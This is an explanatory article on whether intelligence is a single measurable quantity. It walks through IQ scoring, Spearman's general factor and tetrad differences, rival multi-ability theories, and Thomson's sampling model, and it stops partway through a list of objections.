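# Is intelligence one real quantity, or only the absence of stupidity?

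## Mental tests, the general factor and three meanings of "absence of stupidity"

Human intelligence, as psychologists study it, is a very general mental capability that people use to reason, plan, solve problems, grasp complicated ideas and learn from experience. *The Neuroscience of Intelligence* (Haier) and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) both start from a definition of this kind, which the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in 1997. Researchers estimate the capability with tests, and most of the field rests on the finding that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, even when the tests look nothing alike.

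The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904. Psychologists have replicated it ever since, and have argued for just as long about what it shows. Some infer a single general ability from it, while others explain it as the result of many separate processes. Still others suspect that high scorers have nothing special and are merely less stupid than everyone else. That suspicion may be a hypothesis or a play on words, and telling which takes some groundwork.

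### Tests, correlations and factors

A battery is a set of different tests given to the same people. A current example is the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), which Pearson published in 2024 for people aged 16 to 90. Its ten main subtests cover verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning (working out unfamiliar problems), working memory (holding things in mind while using them) and processing speed. They take about an hour, and seven of them are enough for an overall score. Deary and colleagues' examples of typical tasks in this kind of testing include copying a flat pattern with blocks, repeating digits backwards, and turning numbers into symbols against the clock.

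When a few hundred people take two of those tests, the correlation between their scores is a number from −1 to +1. At +1 the scores lie on a straight rising line, so anyone who knew a person's score on one test could predict the other without error. At 0 one score doesn't help predict the other. At −1 the scores lie on a straight falling line, and the people who do best on one test do worst on the other. Height and weight, to use Haier's example, correlate positively but imperfectly, because taller people tend to weigh more but there are plenty of exceptions. A correlation doesn't show why two things go together. Salt consumption and cholesterol might be correlated because a poor diet raises both, and two mental tests might be correlated because one ability affects both scores, or for some other reason.

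Scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively. Deary and colleagues report that the American psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found positive correlations among the tests in all of them, including studies by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. The pattern is less consistent for single questions than for whole tests, and *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, points to low, zero and even negative correlations among the items of many IQ tests.

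The pattern also describes populations, and an individual may not fit it. Kim Peek could recall facts from thousands of books, but he had quite a low IQ and could not look after himself.

Ten tests give 45 correlations, one for each pair, which is too many to take in by eye. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods, the first devised by Spearman, that try to summarise the correlations with a few variables called factors. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. Haier illustrates this with a pyramid of invented figures. It has fifteen tests at the bottom and five group factors above them (reasoning, spatial ability, memory, speed and vocabulary), each shared by only some of the tests. The general factor, or *g*, is at the top and summarises what all the tests have in common. One of the reasoning tests has a loading of 0.93 on the reasoning factor, which correlates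 0.96 with *g*. That test's loading on *g* is therefore about 0.89 (0.93 × 0.96), provided that *g* bears on the test only through reasoning. The vocabulary factor has a weaker correlation with *g*, at 0.74.

Squaring a loading gives the share of people's differences on a test that the factor accounts for, here about 79%. The share is much lower over a whole battery of varied tests, around 40% according to Deary and colleagues.

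A general factor is a summary of scores. It is a further claim that a general ability, meaning a single capacity in the mind or brain, causes that factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, likewise separates "psychometric g", a statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a possible cause of it. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, think the regularity exists but has no single cause. They blame much confusion in the field on people who treat a statistical model as a psychological theory.

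### What an IQ score is

An IQ score is a rank that has been through a conversion. It helps to follow one from the start.

Test-makers first choose their questions. As Anderson (2017), in *Binet's Error*, describes the procedure, they measure how hard a question is by the proportion of people who get it right, and they keep only those questions on which success goes with success on the rest. (So positive correlations among the questions *inside* one test are partly the test-maker's doing. That leaves open why a vocabulary test should correlate with a block puzzle.) Someone then sits the finished test and gets, say, 31 questions right out of 40. By itself the 31 means nothing much. To interpret it the publisher needs a norm sample, a group of people who stand in for the population; Pearson (2025) gives 2,020 people for the WAIS-5. The scorer finds where 31 falls among people of the same age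 and turns that position into a point on a bell curve with its middle at 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average, of 15:

IQ = 100 + 15*z*

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations the person is above or below the average. About 68% of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score 130 or higher. The 15 is a convention. According to *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, the Culture Fair Intelligence Test uses 16, so a person two standard deviations above the average scores 130 on a Wechsler test and 132 on that one.

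The word "quotient" in "intelligence quotient" is left over from an earlier scoring method. The German psychologist William Stern divided a child's mental age (the age at which the child's score would be average) by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performs like a typical eight-year-old scores 133. This method fails for adults because mental age stops rising somewhere between 14 and 18. An ordinary 36-year-old with a mental age of 18 would score 50. The Wechsler tests replaced this ratio with a score based on distance from the average.

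The IQ scale has no zero. A person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than a person with an IQ of 100, as Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, because the figures have meaning only by comparison with other people. A whole population could therefore get better at every test while its average IQ stayed at 100, as long as publishers kept renewing the norms. Stern himself wrote in 1938 that whoever takes the number to sum up a person's intelligence "leaves off where psychology should begin", in a passage reprinted in *William Stern*, an article on his research programme.

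### A shared capacity, and the differences between people

People constantly confuse two meanings of "intelligence". It can mean the capacity to learn a language, follow a story, or plan a journey, which practically all humans have and stones lack. It can also mean the *differences* between people in how well they do such things. Deary and colleagues explicitly use the word in this second sense, and IQ concerns only these differences.

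Two legs are essential to running, but the number of legs predicts almost nothing about who wins a race, because nearly every runner has two. Similarly, a mental capacity that everyone had equally would not explain differences in IQ scores, however much thinking depended on it.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has complained that writers on artificial intelligence confuse general intelligence, as measured by IQ scores, with an ability to do anything in any domain. He says the IQ concept comes from the study of differences between people. He gives the example of their habit of picturing a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, as something like an "IQ 900 person (whatever that would mean)".

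Working out what an IQ of 900 would mean supports him. It lies more than 53 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, the top scorer among eight billion people would land at roughly 195, and a score of 900 would require a population size more than 600 digits long. Because the scale ranks people against each other, there are too few people for it to extend anywhere near 900.

Miller goes further and says that treating general intelligence as a distinct mental faculty seriously misunderstands the research. That view is still disputed, but his distinction does not depend on it.

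The two uses give different results for a growing child. A girl who scores 100 at both six and ten has become far more capable, but her IQ hasn't changed. Anderson suspects that the two also involve different mental processes, so that a brighter child is not just further along in development. He reads the evidence as tying differences between people to the speed at which they process information, and growth during childhood to executive functions, the processes that hold a goal in mind, suppress a wrong response or switch between tasks.

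There is also some direct evidence that patterns across people poorly describe a single mind. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports on 101 young adults who each did nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over six months, which let the researchers examine which abilities rose and fell together from day to day in one person. The general factor was much less prominent there than in the usual comparison between people, and the structure varied from one person to the next. This is a single sample of young adults, and daily changes in performance are not the same thing as how a mind is organized. Still, correlated scores across people are clearly not enough to show that a single capacity underlies each person's performance.

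### One, real, a quantity

The question of whether intelligence is one real quantity combines several questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

A single general factor may capture what matters about people's scores, or verbal, spatial and other group factors may matter so much that a single number would leave out most of what people want to know.

The general factor may or may not be real in the sense of being a cause. It could be like a consumer price index, a single number that statisticians compute carefully but that doesn't make bread expensive. It could also be more like an infection, which causes fever and many other symptoms.

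Intelligence might be real and still be measurable only as a ranking, not as a quantity that comes in amounts. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which scratches which. Diamond gets 10 and corundum 9, but the numbers give only the order, and the step from 9 to 10 is much bigger than the step from 8 to 9. Specialists disagree about what kind of scale IQ is. Haier classes it as an interval scale, on which equal gaps should represent equal differences, but warns that a change from 100 to 103 is not the same as a change from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of how schools use IQ to diagnose learning disabilities, treats the scores as a ranking at best.

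### When "absence of stupidity" has content

Haier lists "the opposite of stupidity" among the everyday definitions of intelligence that are no use for research. As it stands, he is right. Suppose someone decides to measure stupidity by counting wrong answers. The person who got 31 out of 40 now scores 9. Everyone's place is the same as before, read from the other end. Nor do the correlations change, because turning both scales upside down cancels out:

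*r*(−*X*, −*Y*) = *r*(*X*, *Y*)

People who make many mistakes on one test tend to make many on the others, and this correlation is exactly as strong as the one between right answers. A factor analyst who counted mistakes instead of right answers would extract a general factor of stupidity, with loadings of the same size, accounting for the same 40% or so of the differences in scores. Test correlations therefore cannot show whether the factor should be called intelligence or the absence of stupidity.

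The phrase "absence of stupidity" is meaningful only if the two ends of the scale differ in a way that would remain if their labels changed. There are at least three places to look for such a difference.

One meaning concerns causes. On the *damage account*, people differ in intelligence mainly because they carry different amounts of genetic or developmental harm. Ten cars of the same model would differ in a similar way after ten years on the road. One might have a worn clutch and another a clogged filter, and the quickest would have the same parts as the rest but the fewest faults. Kevin Mitchell, a neurogeneticist at Trinity College Dublin, proposed the genetic version on his blog. Smithsonian magazine's *Is There a Gene That Makes People Stupid?* reports his argument that natural selection long ago spread the mutations that raised intelligence through the whole population. In Deccan Herald's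 summary, people still vary in the load of mutations they carry, so he suggested studying "the genetics of stupidity".

The *low-end account* holds that intelligence tests detect low ability well but give little information about differences above it. A driving examiner who asks learners to read a number plate from twenty metres will identify those with poor eyesight but won't learn which of the others could have read it from forty. The suspicion has some historical basis, since French officials commissioned the first modern test to find children who could not keep up at school (Haier, Colom and Hunt, *The Science of Human Intelligence*).

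According to the *error account*, being intelligent consists in making few errors against some standard of correct thought or action. In a school dictation, for example, the best speller is the child who makes the fewest mistakes. Good spelling consists of nothing else, and no one can do better than a page without mistakes.

One of these accounts can be true while another is false. For instance, harmful mutations might be so numerous and so small in effect that they spread people smoothly over the whole range. The damage account would then be true, but a good test would still distinguish the very able from the merely able. The accounts also put the ceiling, the highest value that a measure or an ability can reach, in different places. In the damage account, the ceiling is a car with no faults, which is as good as that model gets, though a different model might be faster. In the low-end account,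 only the eye test has a ceiling, and the eyesight of the people who pass may vary well above it. In the error account, the ceiling is zero errors, which limits intelligence itself only if the standard of correctness covers everything that intelligent people do.

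## One ability behind every test, or several

The damage, low-end and error accounts all place people on a single scale but differ on what it measures. If people had, say, seven unrelated abilities, there would be seven scales. Someone could have few faults in one ability and many in another, and it would make little sense to ask whether intelligence as a whole was the absence of something. Spearman thought that one ability was involved in every mental task. Most of his rivals thought there were several, and much of the argument between them depended on patterns in correlations that anyone can check by hand.

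### Spearman's two factors

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman compared pupils at a preparatory school by their standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical talent, and how small a difference in pitch they could hear. The pitch experiment had only 33 children, and its main correlation came from just the 22 taking music lessons. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive, from 0.40 to 0.83. Each measure correlated most with classics, then with French, then (with a tie or two) with English and mathematics. Musical talent correlated more with classics (0.63) than with the ability to tell two notes apart (0.40).

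His explanation was that every score has two parts. One part, *g*, is the same for a given person on all the tests. The other part, *s*, belongs to one test only and is unrelated to *g* and to every other *s*. With everything in standard deviations, a person's score on test 1 is

score₁ = *a*₁*g* + *b*₁*s*₁

Here *a*₁ is the test's loading on the general factor and *b*₁ is the weight of the specific part. Their squares add up to 1, because between them the two parts account for all the differences in scores. When two tests correlate, the specific parts can't be responsible, since they have nothing to do with each other. That leaves only *g*, and the correlation is the product of the two loadings:

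*r*₁₂ = *a*₁ × *a*₂

If four tests have loadings of 0.8 (vocabulary), 0.7 (arithmetic), 0.6 (block patterns) and 0.5 (repeating digits), vocabulary and arithmetic should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Each of the other five pairs should likewise correlate at the product of its two loadings.

| | Arithmetic | Blocks | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
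| Blocks | | | 0.30 |

A researcher sees only the six correlations and has to work back from them. There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs, and each gives two correlations to multiply together:

- vocabulary with arithmetic, blocks with digits: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- vocabulary with blocks, arithmetic with digits: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- vocabulary with digits, arithmetic with blocks: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

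The products are equal because each is the same four loadings multiplied together. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman used this equality to test the theory. He called the difference between two such products a tetrad difference. If a single general factor explains all the correlations, every tetrad difference is zero.

The loadings can be calculated from the correlations. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and block, then dividing by the correlation between those two tests, gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. The arithmetic and block loadings cancel, so 0.64 is the square of the vocabulary loading, which is 0.8. The squares of all four loadings are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. Their average is 0.435, so the general factor accounts for 43.5% of the differences in scores in this battery. The specific parts, which include measurement error, account for the other 56.5%.

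Three tests wouldn't have been enough to check the theory, because three loadings can be made to fit almost any three positive correlations. Four tests give six correlations but still only four loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit them. Suppose blocks and digits correlated at 0.50 instead of 0.30, perhaps because the test-maker had put a tight time limit on both. The first product would rise to 0.28 while the other two stayed at 0.168. A single factor could not then explain all six correlations, but the products wouldn't show whether the misfit came from blocks and digits or from vocabulary and arithmetic.

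Real data never fit exactly. In Spearman's 1904 figures for the four school subjects, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. Small samples produce scatter like this even when a theory is true, and Spearman spent years working out how much scatter to allow.

He also thought *g* mattered far more than 43.5% would suggest, because he corrected his correlations for random measurement error, which pulls them toward zero. To check his correction, he had a man and a woman shoot, more than once, at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated at 0.52 with the woman's. His rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, and hers at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives 1.0, which is the right answer, since both had aimed at the same bands.

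In a village school, the same kind of correction raised the average correlation between the children's rated intelligence and the fineness of their senses from 0.38 to 1.01. Spearman concluded that whatever the ratings of intelligence had in common was identical to whatever the sense tests had in common. That conclusion was too strong, because no real correlation exceeds 1, so the 1.01 (and a 1.04 at the preparatory school) suggests that his estimates were rough. Most of the distance from 0.38 to 1 also came from the correction. Using the corrected figures, he put the ratio of the general part to the specific part at 99 to 1 for classics, 74 to 26 for mathematics, 49 to 51 for music, and 19 to 81 for telling weights apart.

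Spearman himself found exceptions. Latin grammar and Latin translation correlated too strongly for *g* alone to explain, partly because some of the children had been learning Latin for longer. So did crossing out every *a* on a page and crossing out every *e*. The overlap between memory for syllables and memory for numbers was more awkward, because it suggested a fairly broad ability to memorise. He called these overlaps group factors. By 1927 he already accepted something between the general factor and the specific ones, though he thought there was surprisingly little of it.

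### What *g* might be

Spearman defined *g* as whatever the tests that satisfy his equation have in common, without saying what it was. He compared this to betting on a playing card by its back, without having seen its face. He guessed that *g* was "mental energy". In this picture, the whole cortex supplies the energy, and separate groups of neurons are engines that run on it. *g* is the amount of energy a person has, and each *s* is the efficiency of one engine. Someone with plenty of energy but an inefficient engine for music would do well at most things and poorly at music.

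Spearman's evidence included an experiment by psychologist Alfred Lehmann, in which people pulled repeatedly against a measuring device while doing sums. In the two cases Spearman reproduced, doing sums reduced the work of pulling by 22% and 20%, although the people had been pulling much harder in one case than in the other. Lehmann pointed out that pipes from a single reservoir share water by a similar rule.

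Even if we accept the rule, it concerns how one person divides effort between two tasks. Everyone's pull might weaken during arithmetic even if high scorers had no more energy than anyone else. Spearman allowed readers who disliked a hypothetical energy to say only that the mind behaves "as if" it existed.

He also saw that *g* could have more than one ingredient. Ability and zeal could both be part of *g* if they mattered in the same ratio on every test, and the three products would still agree. Similarly, a man paid partly in pounds and partly in francs can treat the two as one income if the exchange rate is the same everywhere. A perfect fit would therefore show that people differ along one line on those tests, but not that their position on it has only one cause.

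The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of *g* in the later twentieth century, looked for something easier to measure than energy, and proposed what Krakauer describes as processing speed or neural efficiency. A brain that handles each step faster can finish more of a problem before the early steps fade from memory, which would help with nearly any task. Researchers can test the idea with tasks so easy that nobody fails them, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. Spearman had already calculated a correlation of 0.19 between quick reactions and teachers' ratings of ability, using data that J. Gilbert collected from about 1,100 schoolchildren in 1893. Deary, Der and Ford (2001), in *Reaction times and intelligence differences*, found stronger links among 900 Scots in their fifties. The correlation between quickness and test score was 0.31 with one button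 and 0.49 when people had to choose among four. Even 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in scores, and the correlation doesn't show that speed is the cause.

### Thurstone's primary abilities

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, suspected that Spearman had found a general factor because his method was to look for one first. For *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), Thurstone gave 56 tests to 240 students and searched for factors that each mattered a lot to some tests and hardly at all to the rest. He found about seven, none of them general: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial ability, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

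It may seem odd that a general factor could vanish from tests that all correlate positively. A small case shows how. Imagine two verbal tests that correlate at 0.6, two spatial tests that also correlate at 0.6, and a correlation of 0.3 between any verbal test and any spatial one. Spearman's three products are now 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, so a single factor can't explain the scores. Two other descriptions can:

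- There is a verbal factor and a spatial factor. Each test has a loading of about 0.77 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate with each other at 0.5.
- There is a general factor on which all four tests have a loading of about 0.55. There is also a verbal factor for one pair and a spatial factor for the other, again with loadings of about 0.55, and none of the three factors correlate.

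Both descriptions reproduce every correlation exactly. In the first, two verbal tests correlate at 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.6. In the second, the general factor contributes 0.3 of that correlation and the verbal factor contributes the other 0.3. The first description lists no general factor, but it is still present in the correlation of 0.5 between the two abilities.

Thurstone's 1938 method kept his primary abilities uncorrelated, so it could not show whether they were related. When he and Thelma Thurstone later tested schoolchildren and let the factors correlate, the correlations were positive. Analyzing these correlations brought back a general factor, as the Thurstones reported in *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941). The university students in the earlier study had also been an unlucky choice, because universities turn most low scorers away and tests correlate weakly among people who differ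 little in general ability. Thurstone accepted this indirect general factor, but still thought a profile of several scores was more useful than one total.

Both men's original theories had to be revised, because group factors turned out to be too large to fit Spearman's simple model and too strongly correlated with each other to be independent abilities.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Raymond Cattell, who had studied with Spearman, proposed splitting *g* in two. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule in a sequence of shapes. Crystallized intelligence consists of the knowledge and skills a person has picked up, such as vocabulary. Cattell thought people develop crystallized intelligence by using fluid intelligence to learn.

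Ageing is a good reason for the split. On average, people get worse at unfamiliar reasoning problems from early adulthood onward, while their vocabulary holds steady or grows for decades. A single capacity that simply rose or fell could hardly explain both trends, so a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old with the same total score may have quite different strengths.

Cattell's student John Horn added more broad abilities and dropped *g*. He thought the general factor was a hodgepodge whose contents depended on which tests a researcher included. If so, different test batteries should produce different general factors.

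Proponents of the theory of fluid and crystallized intelligence also expected genes to have more influence on fluid intelligence, since crystallized intelligence depends so much on schooling and culture. According to Johnson and Bouchard (2005), the evidence has repeatedly contradicted this, as Horn himself acknowledged in 1998. This counts against Cattell's account of how the two kinds develop, but not against the distinction between them, which the different effects of age still support.

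### Carroll's hierarchy

John Carroll set out the most widely used arrangement of abilities in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), which re-analysed a century of test data. It has three levels. The bottom level has dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling, memory span, or recognising a shape within a pattern. The middle level has eight broad ones, including fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence, visual perception, memory and learning, and speed. The top level has only general intelligence, which affects a spelling score mainly through the broad ability that includes spelling.

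Carroll's top level resembles Spearman's *g*, and much of his middle level comes from Cattell and Horn. Later researchers merged his scheme with theirs into Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Krakauer notes that Hendrycks and colleagues based a definition of artificial general intelligence on this theory in 2025.

A factor gets to the top of this hierarchy by being shared by more tests than the other factors are, so the choice of tests matters. Carroll conceded this much to Horn, because he thought the general factor in any one set of data partly reflects the tests used. A battery with nine vocabulary tests and one puzzle, for example, will produce a *g* weighted towards verbal ability.

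### Gardner and Sternberg

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) for several intelligences, for reasons that had little to do with factor analysis. He asked whether brain damage could destroy an ability and leave the rest intact, whether there were prodigies or savants in it, whether it had a plausible evolutionary history, and whether people had developed symbols for it, like musical notation. He settled on linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily intelligence, along with the understanding of other people and of oneself. He later added an intelligence for the natural world.

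These criteria do identify separable parts of the mind. They can't settle whether people who are strong in one intelligence tend to be strong in the others, because the strengths of separate parts may still be correlated. A stroke can take away a person's speech without impairing their recognition of faces, yet among healthy people, those who speak best may still be better than average at recognizing faces.

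Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006), in *Beyond g*, gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences and found a large general factor. The tests of language, logic, spatial ability, the natural world and understanding other people all had substantial loadings on it. Loadings were lower for tests that also drew on the senses, movement or personality, such as those of bodily skill and music. Gardner objected that the tests relied on language and logic, so they partly measured those two intelligences even when they were meant to measure others. This is a fair objection to a written test of how well someone understands people. But a theory's defenders have to say which measurements would count, and Gardner never produced a standard set of tests on which his intelligences were independent.

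The results are still consistent with part of his theory, since dancing and singing depend less on *g* than algebra does. Spearman found much the same in 1904, when he estimated that general ability accounted for about half of musical ability. Whether to call it an intelligence or a talent is then mostly a choice of words.

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist then at Yale, proposed three abilities in *Beyond IQ* (1985). Analytical ability is what school and IQ tests reward, creative ability is for dealing with novelty, and practical ability is for getting things done in everyday life. His practical tests included workplace problems, such as how a new manager should deal with a difficult colleague, and he compared people's answers with experts' answers. Solving such problems depends largely on what Sternberg called tacit knowledge, which nobody teaches explicitly. He claimed that practical intelligence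 was distinct from *g* and predicted success at work at least as well.

In 2003 the journal *Intelligence* printed an exchange about the evidence. Nathan Brody re-analysed results from Sternberg's own test of the three abilities and found that the three scores correlated with each other and with conventional intelligence tests. He also found that the test predicted academic achievement largely through what the three scores had in common. Linda Gottfredson reviewed the research on practical intelligence and argued that a few small, poorly documented studies in five occupations could not support such sweeping claims. Sternberg replied that his critics had overlooked much of his group's work, which had used many methods in several countries. His reply didn't fix the main weakness in the evidence. Practical intelligence can rival *g* only if people who show good judgement in one job also show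 it in quite different ones, and studies of tacit knowledge within particular jobs can't establish that.

### Different batteries and different countries

Researchers can test Horn's hodgepodge claim directly by giving the same people several batteries, working out a general factor from each, and seeing whether the factors agree. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) did this in *Just one g* with 436 adults aged 18 to 79. Most were twins from a study of twins reared apart, or the twins' spouses and relatives. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries. One battery emphasised vocabulary and inductive reasoning, another visual patterns, and the third was an early version of the Wechsler scale, in which people mostly give their own answers instead of choosing from a list. No test appeared in more than one battery.

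The researchers built a separate pyramid like Haier's for each battery, with three to five group factors in the middle. They estimated the correlations between the three general factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. The model fitted about as well when they replaced the three general factors with a single one, but clearly worse when they removed the group factors. The data thus support both a single general factor and a set of group factors beneath it.

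These figures are correlations between factors, from which the model has removed measurement error and everything specific to single tests, so a person's actual scores on two batteries will agree less well. The sample was also above average, with a mean IQ of 118.5, though this was scored against norms from 1955.

Johnson and colleagues also distinguished agreement between statistical methods from agreement between sets of tests. Earlier researchers had calculated *g* from one set of tests by several methods and found that the results correlated at 0.93 or higher. That was nearly inevitable, because when many tests all correlate positively, any two positively weighted totals of them come out almost the same. Agreement between general factors from different sets of tests is more informative.

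The tests varied widely in how much they shared with the rest. A puzzle about family trees had the highest loading on *g*, at 0.85, and the three vocabulary tests were close behind. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test that many psychologists treat as the purest measure of *g*, had a loading of 0.67. A test that involved tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of only 0.31. The researchers estimated that the general factor accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. They warned against dismissing the rest as noise, because parts of it appeared in more than one battery.

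*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the exercise with five batteries and a very different group, 500 Dutch seamen of similar age. These batteries had few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. Their general factors correlated with one another at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has only four, similar tasks. The lowest of those correlations was 0.77. Carroll's remark about flavour therefore seems right for narrow batteries, but broad ones don't seem to produce the hodgepodge Horn described.

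Agreement like this doesn't show why the general factor exists. In Godfrey Thomson's rival explanation, each test draws on its own sample of many small processes. This could also produce the agreement, because two broad batteries would sample much the same processes.

Nearly all the early work tested Europeans and North Americans, so the general factor might have been a product of Western schooling. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) gathered 97 sets of test results from 52,340 people outside the industrialised West. The first analysis gave a single factor in 71 of the sets. The other 26 gave several factors, and in 23 of these the correlations between the factors gave a single factor at the next level up. On average, the first factor accounted for 45.9% of the differences in scores, about as much as in Western samples.

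That makes it hard to believe that the general factor is unique to the West. It doesn't show that the tests measure what people in those countries value as intelligence, since researchers can only correlate the tasks they chose to give.

### Whether tests correlate because they are built to

The charge that psychologists create the positive correlations by choosing the tests has some merit. Besides selecting questions that agree with one another, test-makers have often tried out many tests and kept those that correlated best with the rest. Spearman disliked this practice, at least when its users claimed to be taking a fair sample of people's abilities. He remarked that a merchant who prepared a sample of mixed wheat by picking out the inferior grains might get into trouble with the law. Selecting tests this way makes the general factor look bigger, and probably accounts for some of the usual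 40% or so.

In an early study at Columbia University, Clark Wissler compared students' laboratory test results with one another and with their college grades. Spearman reported that the tests correlated with one another at an average of 0.09 and with the grades at 0.06. But the students had a narrow range of ability, and many of the tests were brief, noisy measures of the senses and reactions. Both things push correlations toward zero, so these figures don't reveal much about people in general. They give only weak support to a sceptic's stronger charge that mental tests were practically unrelated until psychologists learned which ones to throw away.

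Selection also didn't produce the correlations Spearman started from. Nobody had designed classics, French and mathematics to go together, or picked the pitch experiment because its results agreed with Latin. Selection within one battery also can't explain why its tests correlate with those in a battery that other people built separately. Some psychologists have even tried to avoid a general factor. Thurstone wanted tests of distinct abilities but found that the abilities correlated. RIOT IQ (2025), a commercial testing site with an interest in the matter, cites the Cognitive Assessment System, which wasn't designed to measure *g* but whose general factor correlated at 0.98 with that of a conventional battery.

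Another version of the charge is that any set of positive correlations would yield a single factor, so finding one in mental tests means little. Spearman answered it with body measurements from 3,000 men. The correlations were all positive, as with mental tests. Broad heads went with broad faces (0.618) and long middle fingers with long forearms (0.846), but head and face breadth were only weakly related to finger and forearm length. A single factor would make the three products roughly equal, but for these four measurements they are 0.52, 0.04 and 0.04. Bodies have a general factor of size in a loose sense, but a single factor can't explain how their dimensions go together. So data could fail Spearman's criterion, and mental tests have since failed it too, though less badly, because of their group factors.

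The finding that all mental tests correlate could still be circular in a subtler way. Spearman was asked, in effect, whether memory or imagination belonged in an intelligence test, and he replied that they did to the extent that they correlated with *g*. If psychologists follow that rule, they will exclude tasks that don't fit, and all mental tests will correlate by definition.

Tasks from outside the usual collection are therefore valuable. In *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, Sternberg and colleagues (2001) tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 in rural Kenya on their knowledge of herbal medicines commonly used there. Scores correlated either negatively or not meaningfully with conventional tests and school achievement. The researchers suggested that some families put their effort into schooling and others into traditional skills. If they are right, a child good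 at learning would do well at whichever the family chose, and the two kinds of knowledge would correlate negatively even if a single ability lay behind both.

Johnson and colleagues mention a related idea from the psychologist Dennis Garlick, that intelligence tests may work because they measure only abilities that everyone has had roughly the same chance to acquire. The positive correlations would then depend partly on a shared upbringing. They would be strongest where children grow up with similar words, numbers and pictures, and weakest where learning one skill takes time away from learning another.

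## How a general factor can arise without a general ability

Three theories explain why mental tests correlate without supposing that a single ability causes the correlation. In the oldest, which Godfrey Thomson published in 1916, different tests draw on some of the same small mental processes. In mutualism, a theory from 2006, growth in one ability promotes growth in others. In process overlap theory, from 2016, many tests require the same few processes of attention and control, so a person who is weak in one of them does worse on every test that requires it. Krakauer notes that in all three theories the general factor exists as a statistic, but no single capacity causes it.

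### Sampling

Thomson, a British psychologist, made his case with dice. Suppose everyone throws 100 dice, one for each element of the mind (writers on the theory usually call these elements bonds). Throwing a six on one die doesn't improve a person's chances on the others. A test-maker then picks some of the dice at random, the same ones for everybody, and adds up each person's throws on those dice.

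Say the vocabulary test uses 64 of the dice and the arithmetic test uses 49. Because the picks are random, arithmetic should land on about 49% of vocabulary's 64 dice, so the two tests should have about 31 dice in common. The correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the two tests' numbers multiplied together:

31.36 ÷ √(64 × 49) = 31.36 ÷ 56 = 0.56

More generally, if two tests draw on proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all the elements, their expected correlation is

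*r*₁₂ = √(*p*₁ × *p*₂)

If block patterns use 36 dice and repeating digits use 25, the six correlations are 0.56, 0.48, 0.40, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, the same as Spearman's model gave for these four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Any single random draw would give slightly different figures, but with thousands of elements the discrepancies become tiny. Spearman took 0.64 to be the share of the differences in vocabulary scores that came from *g*, while in Thomson's model it is the share of the mind's elements that a vocabulary test uses.

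So a table of correlations can't settle whether Spearman or Thomson was right. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* and concluded that no statistical method could distinguish it from Spearman's. *Measuring mental capacity*, a 2013 follow-up, shows how to fit Thomson's model to test scores. It repeats the 2009 conclusion and adds that the two models give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

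*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a page of online notes, tentatively suggests a way around this. With a single factor, people's scores without noise should lie along a line, however many tests they take. With more elements than tests, the scores could spread out in any direction. But nobody observes scores without noise, and in Spearman's model anything specific to one test would also move scores off the line.

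Defenders of Spearman point out that each person's total across all 100 dice is statistically interchangeable with *g*, since it correlates 0.8 with vocabulary, 0.7 with arithmetic, and so on. Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and notes that Thomson himself declined to offer it as a description of how the mind physically works. Tredoux is right about the algebra, but the two models still differ about causes. If Spearman's mental energy existed, a drug that raised it would improve scores on every test. Thomson's total could rise only if individual dice changed, and a drug that raised three of them would improve scores only on tests that used at least one of them.

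Other objections concern the facts. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), list three that Arthur Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, though a narrow test should draw on few elements.
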